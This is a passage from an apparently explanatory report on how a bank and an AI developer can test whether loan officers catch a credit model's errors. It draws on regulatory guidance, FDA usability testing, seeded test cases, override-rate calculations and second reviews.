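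Those students were classifying cells by themselves, though, not checking an AI. In the soldier-spotting experiment described earlier, people's error rates stayed the same no matter how reliable the program was. It is safest to use the real proportion, with ten wrong recommendations among 100 files, but that would take 1,350 hours.

### Checklists and experiments

A regulator could accept something much simpler than this. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act, from checklists to experiments.

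With their sample checklist, an auditor can check quickly and cheaply whether the reviewer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the reviewer has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. But the physicians whom a chatbot misled after 20 hours of AI training might well have met the training requirement. The list could also grow without end, because many conditions affect the result, including the reviewer's skills and shift lengths.

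Experiments measure whether reviewers catch errors, but designing them and interpreting the results requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and one study may not be enough. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. An update that changes which applicants the credit model misjudges would be a good reason to repeat it, because the instructions may then describe weaknesses that no longer exist and omit new ones.

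Neither method settles what counts as fair, because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible. A developer can guard against this by writing down the lowest acceptable c and the highest acceptable f before the test.

They suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment where it gives no clear answer. That order would miss arrangements that pass the checklist but fail in practice, such as the one in the ICO's case study, where a trained manager only glanced at red-rated candidates. Making the experiment an item on the checklist might work better. The developer would run it once for each important type of customer, and the auditor would check that the bank's staff, time limits and documents resemble those in the test. Small deployers would also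 not have to run their own experiments.

### How device makers test instructions

Makers of medical devices already test instructions on users. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) recommends human-factors validation, which checks whether the intended users can operate the finished device without serious mistakes. According to Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance*, the August 2026 revision updated definitions and documentation but kept the central framework of the guidance first finalised in 2016.

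Some devices don't need such a test. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) issued separate guidance on what manufacturers should submit. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) explains that if a new device has no critical tasks (those in which a mistake could cause serious harm), the manufacturer can instead submit its reasons for concluding that it has none.

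Several of the FDA's recommendations from 2016 would suit a test of reviewers:

- **Participants.** They should resemble the real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. The manufacturer's own employees should almost never take part.
- **Instructions.** Participants should have the final version if they would have it in real use, but nobody should tell them to read it.
- **Training.** It should match what users will really get, and some time should pass before the test, from an hour to a day or more, because people forget.
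- **Results.** Observers should record what participants do. Interviews come afterwards and can't replace observation, because a user may make several mistakes without noticing any of them.

The rule about instructions is especially useful because a manual that nobody opens will fail the test. A credit developer could go further by sending the instructions to a bank's risk department and then testing its officers with whatever guidance reaches them.

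Testing the instructions on 15 officers is enough to find many problems. If a confusing sentence would mislead one officer in ten, there is a 79% chance that it will mislead at least one of the 15. But 15 officers are too few to measure a catch rate. With 15 per arm instead of 27, the test above would have only about a 56% chance of detecting a rise in c from 40% to 60%. A developer could therefore use a small test to improve the wording and a larger one to find out whether the final version works.

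The standard for passing also has to differ from the FDA's, which is that results be free of serious mistakes that a better design could prevent. Reviewers of AI output will always miss some errors, so the developer needs a target rate for missed errors.

### Seeded errors in daily work

A test before release can't show whether officers will still follow the instructions months later. The bank can check this by mixing files that contain deliberate errors into the officers' ordinary work.

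Airports have long used a similar method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. The software records how many of these the security officers detect and gives them feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

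Officers at the European airport in the study detected 88% of the added threats. But when 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that about 34% had a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and only 8% of those with bags. If officers recognise some images as fake, the 88% overstates how well they would detect real threats. A bank could make the same mistake by planting a test case with a monthly income of €24, which any bank officer would notice.

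Seeded errors can also change the behaviour they are used to measure. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of an app on which people label medical images for prizes. Users labelled a mix of ordinary images and images on which they received feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the ordinary images throughout. When their share of the feedback images rose from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off in cancer detection. At the bank, where most recommendations are right, frequent seeded errors with feedback could make officers override too many recommendations.

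Seeding fewer errors is therefore safer, but it gives less precise results. If each officer receives 20 seeded errors a year and catches 40% of them, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points for one officer and about seven for ten officers together. The bank can use these catch rates to judge its instructions and procedures, but not to rank its officers.

The seeded files should be copies of closed applications, so that no real applicant receives a decision based on a planted mistake. Officers should know that the bank uses seeded files. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, lists a related option, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

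### What an override rate reveals

The bank already has one figure that costs almost nothing to collect. The override rate r is the share of all recommendations that officers override, and it combines good overrides with bad ones:

r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Officers catch an error only when they override it, so the share of errors they catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the model's error rate. Suppose the model is wrong in 8% of cases and officers override 1% of its recommendations. They catch at most 12.5% of the errors, and they reach that figure only if every override is right. In 1,000 files, at least 70 of the 80 wrong recommendations go through.

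If 35% of the errors are hindsight errors, the officers could have caught only 52 of the 80. They caught at most ten of those, or about 19%. An override rate this low is good evidence that the review isn't working, whatever is in the manual.

A higher override rate is much harder to interpret, because officers who override 8% of recommendations may have caught all 80 errors, or may have reversed 80 correct recommendations and caught none. So a bank can use the override rate to show that its reviewers miss most errors, but not that they catch them.

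The calculation also needs a current error rate for the files that officers review. If an update has cut the model's error rate to 2%, officers with an override rate of 1% could be catching up to half of the errors. If the bank sends officers only the seasonal refusals, 40% of which are wrong, an override rate of 8% would mean that they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes regulators' advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the automated recommendation. An officer who never overrides a recommendation is worth checking, but this is weak evidence of routine acceptance if the officer has reviewed few files or the system rarely makes errors. With an error rate of 8%, there is less than a 2% chance that 50 files contain no errors. With an error rate of 2%, the chance is 36%, so an officer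 who accepted all 50 recommendations may have reviewed them correctly.

### Second reviews and outcomes

To estimate c and f from everyday work, the bank has to check accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Suppose officers override the model's recommendation in ten of 1,000 cases. Senior officers then re-review those ten cases and a random 200 of the other 990, without seeing the model's recommendation or the earlier decision. They find that eight of the overrides were right and 15 of the 200 accepted recommendations were wrong.

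That 7.5% error rate implies about 74 missed errors among the 990. The officers therefore caught about eight of 82 errors, so c was 10%, while f was only 0.2%. Given the sample size, the true c could plausibly be between 6% and 15%, but any value in that range would be a serious problem.

The senior officers will miss some errors too, especially if they see the same incomplete file, so the true catch rate is probably lower than the estimate. The bank could ask a few applicants for more documents to see how many errors both reviewers missed.

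Second reviews of a sample can't replace the first review where the law requires one. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the ICO's draft guidance says that occasional spot checks don't count as meaningful human involvement.

Outcomes take the longest to check, but only they directly measure effective oversight as Gaube and colleagues define it, by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The bank can compare the default rate on loans that officers approved despite the model's recommendation to refuse with the rate on loans that the model also recommended approving. It could also approve a small random share of borderline refusals to learn whether those applicants would repay, but it would have to accept the losses.

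### Who runs each check

| Check | Who runs it | What the bank should share with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Three-arm test | The developer | Officers' time and past applications |
| Seeded errors | The bank, using the developer's software | Catches and misses for each kind of error |
| Override log | The bank | Overrides and acceptances for each kind of case, with reasons |
| Second reviews | The bank's senior officers | The errors they find and the document that revealed each one |
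| Outcomes | The bank | Repayment records, the model's recommendations and the officers' decisions |

The bank holds most of the evidence about real use, and the developer can't tell from overrides alone which errors officers missed. The bank may not consider a low catch rate a risk it must report under Article 26 of the AI Act, so the contract should require the bank to send the figures in the table. It can usually send totals without naming officers or applicants.

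A small bank may have too few wrong recommendations to learn much from its own figures. The developer can combine results from many customers, as long as they all record overrides the same way. The ICO's toolkit also advises keeping the developer's review process separate from the deployer's.

### When rewriting the text is not enough

If officers fail the test and the developer rewrites the instructions, the new version needs to be tested too. The FDA has a similar rule for device makers. When users make mistakes on critical tasks and the manufacturer responds by changing the instructions or adding training, it has to supply new test data showing that the change works.

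The final test of a new version should use new officers and new files. A developer that tests five useless rewrites has about a 12% chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement by luck.

Rewriting an instruction makes sense when officers misunderstood it, for example by thinking "seasonal" applied only to tourism. If they understood it but didn't act on it, the developer should change the software. The FDA ranks changes to the design first, protective measures such as alerts second, and written warnings and training last, because people have to remember the information, may not have it at hand, and gradually forget their training. The credit software could automatically request a full year of accounts whenever the model refuses a seasonal business.

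If officers open the accounts and still can't tell which refusals are wrong, the developer has to improve the model or the bank has to find better information, because neither the instructions nor the screen is causing the problem. Until then, asking officers to review these refusals may do more harm than good.

The arm with no AI shows whether the bank should stop using the model for some applicants. Suppose officers with the model and the instructions get 25% of seasonal applications wrong, while officers with no AI get 15% wrong. The bank should then decide those applications without the model, even if the instructions reduced errors from 30%. If officers with no AI instead get 35% wrong, withdrawing the model would increase errors, so the bank should keep using it while the developer works on fixing it.

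Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example of partial withdrawal. A committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has caused problems and reports the problems to the vendor. The ICO's toolkit suggests agreeing on a fallback in advance, including how long the organisation will work manually while the developer makes repairs. The bank would therefore need enough officers to decide the florist's application without a recommendation.
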